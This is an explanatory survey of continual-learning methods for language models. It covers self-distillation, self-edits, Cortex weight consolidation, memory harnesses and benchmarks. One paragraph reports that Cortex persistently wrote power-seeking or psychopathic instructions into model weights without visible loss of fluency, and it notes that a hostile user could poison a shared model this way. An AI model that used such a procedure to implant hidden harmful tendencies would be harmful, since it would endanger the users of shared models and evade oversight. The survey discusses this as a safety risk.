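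Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger KL divergence damages older abilities, or whether the rule holds for the largest models. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and it can strengthen only answers that the model sometimes gives. A model that wasn't trained on any text about an earthquake will almost never name the regions the earthquake struck, so it gets almost no reward to learn from.

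### Self-distillation

Self-distillation gets around this by letting the model learn from itself after it has seen extra information. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which learns from example answers called demonstrations. One model plays two roles:

1. The student sees only the question and writes an answer.
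2. The teacher, a copy of the model that also sees a demonstration, computes the probabilities it would have given at each token of the student's answer.
3. A gradient step moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

For a question x and a demonstration c, the loss is

KL(π(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, c))

where π is the model's distribution over answers. In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results with the two distributions in the opposite order. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

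This works if the demonstration makes the model better without making it write very differently. Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of a set of tool-use problems by itself and all of them with a demonstration. The teacher, which is the model given a demonstration, had a KL divergence of 0.68 from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT on the same demonstrations. Knowledge seeding in the Sleep framework works similarly.

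To test new knowledge, Shenfeld and colleagues used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended. The indirect questions, such as which countries had needed international aid that year, required the model to use a fact that the question did not mention.

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
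| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Original model with the right article in its context window | 91% | 100% |

SDFT put nearly as much usable knowledge into the weights as a model gets from having the article in its context window. Training on the articles themselves worked poorly, which shows that a model trained on a text may still be unable to answer questions about it.

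In another experiment, one model learned tool use, science questions and medical reasoning in turn. With SDFT it kept each skill while learning the next, but with SFT its performance on a skill fell as soon as training moved on. The methods also differed when Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, was trained on examples that gave only short medical answers. SFT lowered its accuracy on medical questions from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by 29%, while SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened responses by 9%.

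SDFT depends on how well the model learns in context. On science questions, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-weight model, but four points better with 7 billion weights and seven points better with 14 billion. It took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. The student sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text" from the teacher, even though the student was given no text. SDFT also had difficulty making large changes in style, such as getting a model that answers directly to reason first.

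Later work qualifies the advantages of self-distillation. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) concludes from a mathematical analysis that self-distillation and SFT differ little when a model learns a single task, which suggests that self-distillation mainly helps the model keep what it already knew. *iSDFT* (2026), a modified version of the method, adds ten mathematics and coding tests because of concerns that self-distillation can degrade reasoning. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found self-distillation slow to correct outdated facts, but its teacher was the model from the previous stage of training, without a demonstration, so the result may not apply to the original method.

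### Learning from feedback

Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) replaces the demonstration with feedback on the student's own attempt. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give a simple example. A user asks for a program that lists the numbers from 1 to n, the model writes one, and the user replies that n should not be included. The teacher rereads the attempt with this feedback in its context window and lowers the probability of the characters that caused n to appear. For each token, SDPO computes

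log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.1, its score is about −2.1, and training makes the token less likely. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect score close to zero. GRPO instead gives every token in an answer the same score, so the scores don't show where a mistake occurred. If every attempt fails, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing.

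SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 131 competitive programming problems from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. The model was trained and scored on the same problems, with half the test cases reserved for scoring. On science and tool-use tasks with separate test questions, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO averaged 66.6%.

Forgetting was slight under every method. The average score on older abilities was 43.5% before training, 42.4% after SDPO, 41.8% after GRPO and 41.4% after SFT on the teacher's answers. SDPO caused the least forgetting, but only by one point or less.

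Hübotter and colleagues also trained the model on single problems that it almost never solved. On the nine hardest, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs within 2,750 attempts, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model and 35.6% for keeping the feedback in the context window. The initial teacher could solve almost none of the hard problems, so the model surpassed it. Nine problems is a small sample, and the training specialised the model to one problem at a time, but the experiment shows that a model can learn from failed attempts before its first success.

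SDPO needs a capable model and informative feedback. It did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and misleading feedback may teach the model nothing useful. A client's vague complaint about a video is much harder to learn from than an error message that names the faulty line.

### Training data the model writes itself

SDFT still needs someone to supply a demonstration for each question. SEAL, the method on which dreaming in the Sleep framework builds, trains a model to turn a raw passage into its own study material. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, call this material a self-edit. Their training procedure for new facts is as follows:

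1. The model reads a passage and writes several self-edits, each a list of statements that follow from it.
2. For each self-edit, the system trains a separate copy of the model with LoRA.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The system trains the original model to write more self-edits like the one whose copy did best.

Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds of this on Qwen2.5-7B, each with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage. The table shows accuracy on questions about new passages after the model studied either one passage or 200 together.

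| Study material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and statements by the untrained model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

As with the Wikipedia articles, training on the plain text barely helped. Much of the gain came from restating the passage. Practice at writing study material added a further 7.3 points when the model trained on one passage and 2.8 points when it trained on 200. After practice, a model with 7 billion weights wrote slightly better study material for itself than the much stronger GPT-4.1 wrote for it.

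SEAL can also choose training settings. On a small set of ARC puzzles, a Llama model selected its own learning rate and ways of varying the examples. Training it to make these choices raised its success rate from 20% to 72.5%. A configuration designed by people solved every puzzle, but Zweiger and colleagues had picked only puzzles that could be solved this way. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, but both that paper and SEAL limit self-edits to training data and settings.

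SEAL's main weakness is forgetting, which it has no mechanism to prevent. When the model updated its weights after each passage in a series, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined. Two SEAL researchers, Pari and Agrawal, worked on *RL's Razor* soon afterwards, and Agrawal also worked on SDFT.

SEAL is also slow to train. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires fine-tuning and evaluating a whole model, so the 250 self-edits in one round take two to three hours if run one at a time. Each training passage must also come with questions and answers, which workplace documents rarely have.

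### Compressing documents and sessions into trained parameters

*Cartridges* (2025) trains a small cache of keys and values for each document and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model generates questions about the document, and gradient steps adjust the cache so that the model can use it in place of the full text. Some questions are about details, and others combine the document with outside knowledge, such as when the companies named in a report were founded. The model can't forget because its weights don't change, but the system has to store a cache for every document and load the right one.

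*Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) surveys many related methods that store information as numbers a model uses directly, rather than as text it has to read. The quickest methods use a second network that converts a document into LoRA matrices in a single pass, without gradient steps on the document. This shifts computation to training the second network beforehand. Huang and colleagues list safety and interference between memories among the open problems.

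*Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and Zhejiang University, writes documents, instructions and lessons from past tasks into a model's weights. The method starts with a text that helps the model when it is in the context window. The model writes questions for which the text might be useful and answers them with the text in view. Training then teaches the model to give the same answers without the text, by matching both the answer probabilities and the internal states at each layer to those it had with the text.

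Cortex trains only new parameters, which it adds to the MLPs. One version adds low-rank matrices, as LoRA does, and the other adds a few units to each MLP. To limit forgetting, Cortex keeps its questions about earlier texts. Before each update, the current model answers them again, and Cortex trains on those answers too.

Zhang and colleagues measure learning by the share of the text's benefit that remains once the text is gone:

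consolidation rate = (score after training − original score) ÷ (score with the text − original score)

On a set of customer-service tasks, GPT-OSS-20B scored 60.3% by itself, 64.7% with a text of advice and 62.0% after Cortex had written the advice into new MLP units. Cortex therefore kept 1.7 of the 4.4 points gained from the text, a consolidation rate of about 39%. The low-rank version scored 56.3%, a rate of about −92%. Because the text added only 4.4 points, small differences in score produce large differences in this rate. A second measure, the retention rate, is the share of its original performance that the model keeps on material the update should not have affected.

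In the main continual-learning test, Cortex made 50 factual edits to Qwen2.5-14B, one after another. It reached a consolidation rate of 88.9% and a retention rate of 99.8% with new MLP units, and 80.6% and 97.2% with the low-rank version. The best older fact-editing method had a consolidation rate of 28.5%. Cortex also taught models to use 15 recent software packages from their documentation. When Qwen2.5-14B learned all 15 together, it kept 66 to 74% of the documentation's benefit.

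These results are much better than the gradual decline in SEAL, but they come from only 50 short edits. The model with new MLP units gave the updated fact 95.3% of the time when asked directly, but only 49.4% of the time when a question required an inference from it. For example, an assistant told that a client has moved abroad might repeat the new address correctly but still apply the old country's tax rules.

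The new parameters would not have prevented forgetting by themselves. Cortex never changes the weights from earlier updates, yet without its stored questions, accuracy on early facts after 25 more edits was 40.5% with new MLP units and 8.0% with low-rank matrices. With the questions, it was over 96%. New weights alter the computation that the old weights feed into, so the model's behavior can change even when the old weights don't. Replay is therefore still necessary here, in a less resource-intensive form that stores questions instead of whole documents, though the list of questions grows with each update.

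Cortex also complicates the case for on-policy training. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SDFT did better when the student wrote its own answers during training than when it learned from a fixed set of the teacher's answers. Cortex uses a fixed set, yet on software documentation it learned more (66 to 74%) than a method that trains on the student's latest answers (41%). The two methods differ in other ways too, and Cortex's answers still come from the model itself. It may be enough for training answers to resemble the model's own, even if they aren't regenerated at every step.

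Converting documents into weight updates in a single pass was much less reliable when facts accumulated. One such method, Doc2LoRA, had a consolidation rate of 95% for single facts on Qwen3-4B, but only 24% when the model had to learn a batch of facts together.

### The costs of a model that keeps changing

All these methods need someone other than the model to decide what it should learn. SDFT needs good demonstrations, and SEAL needs questions with answers. Zhang and colleagues wrote the Cortex texts by hand and adapted them to each model where necessary. For agent tasks in simulated environments, they kept only successful attempts. They describe extracting useful experience from everyday use and checking it as a separate problem.

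Small updates reduce the storage needed to keep separate weights for each user. A full copy of a 14-billion-weight model takes about 28 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so copies for a million users would take 28 petabytes. The smallest version of Cortex added 0.74 million parameters per fact, so fifty facts would take about 74 megabytes per user, or 74 terabytes for a million users. Cortex can merge these parameters into the model's ordinary weights, but each user would then need a full copy again. To avoid this, a company has to store the additions separately and run them alongside a shared model, which makes it harder to process many users' requests together, as with Titans.

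Any update can also change a model's behaviour unintentionally. When Cortex trained models to refuse questions about particular people or things, their scores on closely related questions fell by roughly 9 to 20 points on a 100-point scale, while their general reasoning scores fell by at most 3.3 points. Testing only general ability would have missed most of the damage. Even editing plain facts can have unintended effects. After four older editing methods were each used to make the same 50 factual edits, Qwen2.5-14B repeated itself or ran to the length limit in 86 to 91% of its answers about those facts.

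Training can write harmful tendencies into a model as well as useful knowledge. Zhang and colleagues applied Cortex to short instructions telling Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models to behave in a power-seeking or psychopathic way. The models kept about 95 to 100% of the instructions' effect after the instructions were removed. Where fluency was measured, it stayed at 99 to 100% of its original level, so a reader would not have noticed a drop in writing quality. A hostile user who could choose what a shared model learned might use the same procedure, and the change would be harder to find in the weights than in a file of saved notes.

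The forgetting tests for SDFT, SDPO and Cortex cover general knowledge, reasoning, coding, writing and following instructions, but not whether a model still refuses dangerous requests, so a high retention score is little evidence of safety. Testing also takes time. In the 50-edit experiment, Zhang and colleagues checked general abilities only after every fifth edit, using samples of the full tests. A company that updated one shared model each night would need to repeat its safety tests each night, and one that gave every user separate weights would have a different model to test for each user.

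## Memory kept outside the weights, and tests that compare it with weight updates

An agent can learn with fixed weights if its harness, the software around the model, saves something from each task for later ones. This works even with commercial models whose weights outsiders can't train, and the agent can use a lesson in the very next task.

### Ways to learn with fixed weights

The simplest method saves complete records of past tasks and puts them all back into the context window. When the history grows too long to fit, the harness has to select which records to include. In retrieval, it converts each record and each new request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. It then fetches the records whose embeddings are closest to that of the request. The harness can also store summaries, which take up less room but lose detail, or skills, which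 are procedures the agent can repeat, such as the steps for exporting a report from an accounting program.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists four requirements for memory: the system must preserve a record, retrieve it, use it, and perform better as a result. A record may still be in the database but rank too low for the harness to retrieve it, which the paper calls "functional forgetting".

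More elaborate methods use a language model to review the agent's attempts and select what to record. Four of these methods appear repeatedly in recent tests.

| Method | What it changes | How it makes the change | What a later task receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | A store of short lessons | A model distils each finished task into a lesson | The most similar lessons |
| GEPA | Instructions in the prompt | A model reviews attempts and rewrites the prompt, and the versions that score best on sample tasks survive | The whole new prompt |
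| ACE | A playbook of short entries | A model reviews attempts, then adds, keeps or drops entries | The whole playbook |
| Meta-Harness | The prompt, notes, skill files and the code that runs the agent | A coding agent proposes edits and keeps those that raise the score on validation tasks | The whole edited workspace |

GEPA and Meta-Harness resemble training, with text and code in place of weights. Like reinforcement learning, they need a score for each attempt.

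### A rule that helps one task and harms another

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a function that adds up sales from day 1 to day 30. After its first attempt, the function stops at day 29 and fails a test. The agent writes a rule, "when a loop runs over a range, include the last element", and saves it. A week later it gets a similar bug, the harness retrieves the rule, and the fix works the first time.

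Next, the agent must split the numbers 1 to 6 into groups of three. The harness retrieves the rule again because this task also involves loops and ranges. The agent includes the element at the end of each range and produces the groups [1, 2, 3, 4] and [4, 5, 6]. The rule was right for the task it came from, but the agent had written it too broadly.

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, measured this kind of damage. Their agent, which used the model Qwen3-Coder-Next, repaired faults from nine families in small programs over 12 rounds. After each round it could save a rule of 360 characters if the rule passed tests on the current family and families it had already met. In each of the first eight runs, the agent saved a single rule, about boundary errors like the one in the example.

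When the agent used this rule for every task, its score on boundary errors rose by 0.398 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its scores on other task families fell by as much as 0.461. Its average over the whole run was 0.713, compared with 0.775 for an agent that saved nothing. When it used the rule only for boundary errors, the average was 0.816. The tests run before saving a rule could check only for harm to earlier families, and boundary errors came first, so the tests missed the harm to later ones.

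In 27 further runs with the families in varying order, an agent with a separate rule for each family averaged 0.848. An agent that applied its latest rule everywhere averaged 0.785, and one with no saved rules averaged 0.793. The first agent saved 63 rules across these runs, and none lowered its next score. However, the harness had a label for each task's family, whereas an agent in an ordinary job would have to work out the family itself. With a learned classifier in place of the labels, the average fell to 0.810. Deliberately retrieving the wrong rule was worse than having no rule. The agent returned to a family with a saved rule 17 times but never improved the rule, because no replacement passed the tests.

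Another remedy is to correct a rule after it misleads the agent. ReHarness, a method from Xiao, Lu and colleagues' *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026), rereads the notes used for each task and revises them based on the result. In the coding example, it might change the rule to "include the last element if the instructions count it". In one test, an agent had learned that a database kept its prices in a column called "prc". After the database changed, the agent still looked only there and failed, because the answer was in a new column, "prc_v2". ReHarness rewrote the note to tell the agent to list all price-like columns, and the agent soon answered a similar question correctly.

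### Forgetting with fixed weights

Fixed weights don't prevent forgetting, because new instructions can displace or contradict old ones. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the methods in the table on Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. The agent worked through blocks of 50 training tasks. Each block contained one kind of task, and nobody told the agent when the kind changed. After each block, the researchers tested the agent on separate tasks of every kind and subtracted the score of its starting harness. They did this for four sequences of blocks, and the table shows the averages in percentage points.

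| | GEPA | ReasoningBank | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on a kind of task just after training on it | 6.2 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Loss on a kind of task caused by training on others | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Gain over all kinds at the end | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

All three methods therefore produced some lasting improvement, but the method that learned the most also had the largest losses. GEPA puts the same rewritten prompt in front of every task, so each lesson affects all of them, while ReasoningBank adds only the lesson that best matches the request.

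In one sequence, the lessons from two blocks of tasks conflicted. In the first block, users left out information that the agent needed, so it had to learn to ask for it. In the second, users supplied everything, and the agent lost points for unnecessary questions. Under GEPA, the share of first-block test tasks in which the agent asked a question rose from about 5% to 29.8%, then fell to 11.2% after the second block. GEPA's accuracy gain on those tasks shrank from 15.5 points to 2.5. ReasoningBank kept all its lessons but often retrieved the wrong ones, because users worded the two kinds of request almost identically. At the end, it retrieved a second-block lesson for 52% of the first-block test tasks.

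In one sequence of tasks, from science experiments to software tools to databases, GEPA added new sections to the prompt, kept the old ones word for word and forgot nothing. In another, it compressed seven sections about databases from 3,386 characters to 1,034 and lost the 4 points it had gained on one database. Mixing the kinds of task together cut GEPA's final gain in that second sequence from 5.8 points to 0.9. Mixed material helps prevent forgetting when a developer trains weights, so remedies for one kind of memory don't necessarily work for the other.

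A harness can also test each change against old cases before accepting it. Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, tried this with the model Qwen3.5-9B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. An agent that rejected any change that broke a saved case finished with 61.7% of tasks solved and 2.6% average forgetting. Without that limit, the agent solved 63.0% but averaged 10.9% forgetting. With a fixed harness, it solved 47.1%. The limit therefore reduced forgetting and only slightly reduced the share of tasks solved, though MemRL, an existing memory method without this check, did nearly as well, with 60.7% solved and 1.8% forgetting. The check resembles replay because the system has to keep old examples and run them again for every proposed change.

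### Measuring learning instead of ability

A high score on a late task may only mean that the model was good at such tasks from the start. To isolate the effect of experience, researchers can compare an agent that keeps its memory with an identical agent whose memory they erase before each task. Suppose one agent solves 60% of tasks without memory and 62% with it, while another solves 30% and 45%. The first agent is more able, but the second has learned more. A common measure divides the improvement by the room for improvement:

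normalized gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

The first agent's gain is 2 ÷ 40 = 0.05, and the second's is 15 ÷ 70 = 0.21.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around such a measure. It covers six kinds of work, including changing an unfamiliar codebase, exploring a database, predicting sales and playing poker against opponents with exploitable habits. Agents often read too much into their latest observations or failed to reuse what they had learned. Keeping the plain history in the context window worked better than using systems designed to manage memory.

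Xiao and colleagues later ran the same test on newer models and got a similar result. The table shows normalized gains.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.042 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.073 | 0.065 | 0.040 |
| GEPA, adapted to learn from one task at a time | 0.076 | 0.239 | 0.132 |
| Mem0, which saves and retrieves short facts | 0.103 | 0.220 | 0.092 |
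| Five most relevant past records | 0.165 | 0.268 | 0.190 |
| Complete history | 0.191 | 0.299 | 0.234 |
| ReHarness | 0.217 | 0.317 | 0.233 |

These agents did learn, since every gain in the table is above zero. But even the best method achieved less than a third of the possible improvement. ReHarness had only a small lead over the complete history on this test, though its lead was larger when Xiao and colleagues averaged the results across this test and two others. ReHarness gained very little at poker, where luck often made it hard to tell whether the agent had played well.

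The complete history may succeed because the tests are short. Continual Learning Bench has 12 to 120 tasks for each kind of work. An agent that worked for months would eventually fill any context window, and rereading the history would become expensive long before then. One run with Claude cost about $314 with the complete history, $254 with ReHarness and $85 with the five most relevant records.

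Other tests control for experience in different ways. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) gives agents 100 advanced tasks in simulated environments, both without preparation and after practice on two related basic tasks. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), AgentCL, released in June 2026, uses controlled sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks to test how well memory works and whether agents can combine what they learned in separate tasks. The same paper applies this approach to machine-learning research, measuring how the material an agent has kept from earlier projects changes its starting point, experiments and final result.

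### Prompts and weight updates on the same tasks

Most of these tests compare one kind of external memory with another. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the July 2026 study, compared external memory with weight updates, mostly on the same model, Qwen3-8B. GEPA and ACE changed the prompt, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT), self-distillation (SDFT), GRPO and SDPO changed the weights. The study also included two methods that compress context, Cartridges and In-Place TTT. It compared each method with the original model, so it measures learning.

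| What changed | Test | Most successful | Least successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Tool use, then finance, then biology | SDFT | GEPA, which forgot most |
| Individual facts | Wikipedia facts that changed between November 2025 and February 2026 | GRPO | SFT and SDFT, which learned almost nothing in the cleaned version |
| A slow trend | Predicting share prices from company reports, 2015 to 2020 | SDFT and Cartridges | GRPO, GEPA and ACE |
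| The state of an app | Chains of linked tasks in web apps such as Gmail | ACE and SFT both helped | No direct comparison |

In the first test, the model saw 500 examples of each subject in turn. GEPA raised its finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above the original model's. Scores for the two compression methods stayed roughly flat or declined. One of them, In-Place TTT, resets its fast weights after every input, so those weights could hardly have produced a lasting gain.

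The second test measured whether a model could replace outdated facts while retaining the others. In the first version, GEPA got the highest score on changed facts, 0.24 on the last of three sets, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GEPA also selected its prompts by their scores on validation questions about changed facts, which may have inflated its results. SDFT appeared to do serious damage, as its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.30 to 0.15.

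Much of that damage came from the test. Many of the supposed changes were edits to formatting or lists, and nearly right answers got no credit. After the researchers removed such edits and allowed partial credit, SDFT no longer harmed the unchanged facts, though it didn't learn the new ones either. GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22 on the last set, compared with 0.17 for the original model. Reinforcement learning still updated facts best, but by a modest margin.

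In the third test, the model predicted whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after its annual report. The original model was right about half the time. By the end, SDFT reached about 62% on later years, while GRPO got worse because chance price movements rewarded many bad predictions. The SDFT result is weak evidence that it found a real pattern, because there were only 50 test reports per year. At that size, 62% in one year means 31 correct predictions, and random guessing would do at least as well about 6% of the time.

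The fourth test is closest to ordinary work. An agent might have to create a label in Gmail, rename it and apply it to a particular email, and it passed only if it completed every step. On three-step chains, an ACE playbook raised the success rate of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model from 32.4% to 46.5%, and SFT raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from zero to 40.0%. These results don't establish which method is better, because the models differed and SFT used successful runs by a larger model, whereas ACE used the agent's own attempts. ACE also wasn't tested on held-out chains, so part of its gain may come from remembering particular tasks. Success fell steeply on longer chains with both methods, and even with SFT the agent completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

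The study's main finding, that the best method depends on what changes, is better supported than its ranking of methods. Each weight-update method took only about 16 gradient steps per stage in the first three tests. That may be why SDFT learned so few new facts here, although the original version had put nearly all the details of recent disasters into a model's weights. The study also left out SDFT's demonstrations and changed SDPO to learn from pairs of better and worse answers instead of from feedback on the model's attempts. GEPA and ACE might also do better if a stronger model wrote the prompts.

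### The Continual Learning Exam

The *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, is much closer to the work of an employee. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 "ladders", which cover 89 professional roles. Each ladder is a series of five assignments in one job. In one, the agent works for a team that designs computer chips. It first lists the bug fixes in a newer version of the team's processor design, then uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter. Then it adapts the fixes to the old design, checks the security of the result, and writes a notice for customers who bought earlier chips.

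The weights stay fixed, but the harness can carry notes and skills from one ladder to the next. An agent must pass each level of a ladder to reach the next level. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the 600 levels with one submission per level. When it received feedback after a failure and could try a second time, it passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 28 of the 120 ladders (23.3%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2% of the levels with the same feedback and second attempt.

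These scores measure ability at long, connected jobs, but not how much of that ability came from experience. The exam's designers say that resetting the harness before each ladder would isolate the knowledge carried over from earlier ladders, but they report no such comparison. Allowing a second attempt raised the median system's score by 5.3 points, but that gain combines the effects of the feedback and the extra try.

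The decline from the first level to the fifth also does not show a failure to learn. To pass a level, an agent must satisfy every item on its checklist, and the average checklist grows from about 19 items to 37. If an agent got each item right 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass the shorter list 56% of the time and the longer one 32% of the time. An agent that fails an early level also automatically fails all the later ones.

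Among ladders on which an agent had passed every previous level, the median pass rate rose from 55% at the second level to 80% at the fifth. This rise may not reflect learning, because agents passed the first four levels on few ladders, and those were probably the ones that suited them best.

The harness made a large difference. With feedback, six models passed an average of 28.2% of levels in the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Better memory may explain part of this gap, but so may better handling of tools and files. The automatic grader also adds uncertainty. It agreed with people on 96.9% of checklist items, but one failed item fails the whole level, so a small error rate can change many results.

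### No trend across models yet

To show that continual learning is improving, a test would have to measure how much successive models gain from experience. Each of the main tests measures only part of this.

| Test | Length | Models | Compares results with and without experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Continual Learning Exam* | 120 ladders in a row | 11 main models, plus two more versions of Gemini Flash | No |
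| Continual Learning Bench, as run by Xiao and colleagues | 12 to 120 tasks | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.7 Flash | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Up to 200 training tasks | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Yes |
| *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* | Up to six stages | Mainly Qwen3-8B | Yes |
| Cheng and colleagues | 12 rounds | Qwen3-Coder-Next, GPT-OSS-120B | Yes |

The exam's results come closest to a series over time, because its designers ran three generations of Gemini Flash in the same harness. With one submission per level, Gemini 3.6 passed 21.0% of levels, Gemini 3.7 passed 25.3% and Gemini 3.8 passed 21.2%. With feedback, they passed 23.5%, 33.7% and 30.7%. Three versions of one company's smaller model are too few to establish a trend, and without a memory-free comparison the results are weak evidence about learning. Xiao and colleagues ran Continual Learning Bench on three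 models from different companies, so those results don't form a series.

Stronger models may appear to learn less. When Cheng and colleagues repeated their experiment with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, separate rules for each family raised its average only from 0.909 to 0.914, about 5% of the room for improvement, compared with 27% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. The stronger model could already repair most of the programs, so the rules added little. A fair series of tests would therefore need tasks that depend on information no model could have learned in training, such as a particular client's habits, so that experience is still useful to the strongest models.

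The tests are also short compared with a job. Claude Opus 5 worked for 59 hours on the exam with feedback, spread across 120 separate ladders of at most five assignments each. None of these tests has an agent work for the same client for months, as Patel's example of a video editor would require.

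## How far the results build on one another and hold up at scale

Later methods for learning during use openly reuse earlier ones, so ideas in this field accumulate, but tested gains do so less reliably. Researchers have tried most of the methods only in small models, and the few that reached very large models don't enable those models to retain what they learn.

### From fast weights to today's methods

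As early as 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut used fast weights to "deblur old memories" that later learning had damaged. In 1992, Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a system in which a slowly changing network writes to the fast weights of another. In 2020, researchers looking for a form of attention that needed less compute developed linear attention, and a year later Schlag and colleagues showed that it was essentially Schmidhuber's method.

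Schlag and colleagues also proposed an improvement, DeltaNet, which began a series of designs that each change one part of the rule for updating a matrix memory W.

| Design | Update rule | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention (2020) | W ← W + vkᵀ | A store of fixed size in place of a growing cache |
| DeltaNet (2021) | W ← W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ | A new value can replace an old one |
| Gated DeltaNet (2024) | W ← αW + β(v − αWk)kᵀ | The whole memory fades at one rate |
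| Kimi Delta Attention (2025) | W ← WD + β(v − WDk)kᵀ | Different parts of the memory fade at different rates |

Here k and v are a token's key and value, β is the strength of the write, and α is a number between 0 and 1. D is a diagonal matrix with a separate fading rate for each dimension of the key. If all the rates are equal, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) becomes Gated DeltaNet, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains. Suppose a memory holds 2 under the key (1, 0) and 3 under the key (0, 1). With α = 0.5, Gated DeltaNet fades them to 1 and 1.5 before the next write. KDA can keep the first at 2 and fade only the second.

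The 2024 test-time training layer belongs to the same series. Tandon and colleagues note that it follows the DeltaNet rule when its memory is linear. The layer's memory is itself a model in training and could be any network, although Irie and colleagues had already used MLPs as fast weights inside each layer. Titans then combined an MLP memory with decay and momentum, and Hope made more of that memory adjustable.

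TTT-E2E builds mainly on dynamic evaluation, which Tomas Mikolov pioneered and Krause and colleagues extended in 2018, and on meta-learning, which supplies its outer loop. The best-known version of meta-learning, MAML (2017), learns from a whole data set at a time and so needs many data sets, while TTT-E2E learns from ordinary texts.

Clark and colleagues had already combined these ideas. They added an MLP to the end of a Transformer, trained its starting weights, and updated it with a next-token gradient step after each chunk of text. The model predicted text better but took no less computation to run, because it still used full attention. Tandon and colleagues, who call this the work closest to their own, replaced full attention with a sliding window and placed the updated MLP layers between attention layers, which proved critical for keeping the gain in larger models.

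Some of this work rediscovered earlier methods. Linear attention is a reinvention of the 1992 method, and Liu and colleagues later proved that many key-value-binding designs are more elaborate forms of linear attention.

### What reached large released models

Gated DeltaNet and KDA are the members of this family that companies have built into very large models. Alibaba's first attempt, the 80-billion-weight Qwen3-Next, did worse than the smaller Qwen3-32B, but it had trained on only 15 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3. Marie (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, argues that the 397-billion-weight Qwen3.5 showed conclusively that Gated DeltaNet works well at scale. According to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 397B A17B*, the model's 60 layers repeat a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer.

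Moonshot, another Chinese company, introduced KDA in October 2025 in Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion weights. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, which the AI researcher Raschka describes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and uses KDA in 69 of its 93 layers, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, keeps all 69 KDA layers.

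Other companies have adopted Moonshot's design. Upstage's Solar Open 2 has three KDA layers for each attention layer (Raschka, 2026, *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*), and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash has 34 KDA layers and 11 attention layers (Raschka, *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*). The development from DeltaNet to these models is the field's clearest example of small changes that built on one another and kept working at a much larger scale.

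These layers don't provide lasting learning, however. A KDA layer changes a matrix while the model reads, but this matrix is only working memory. Its contents don't pass into the trained weights, and an unrelated session starts with it empty. SGLang, a project that makes software for running models, describes it as a fixed-size state "overwritten in place". In K3, each matrix has 128 rows and 128 columns, according to Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, so it has room for only 128 keys at right angles to one another. If every KDA layer has the 96 attention heads listed in K3's specification, the matrices hold about 109 million numbers in total, while the model has 2.8 trillion trained weights.

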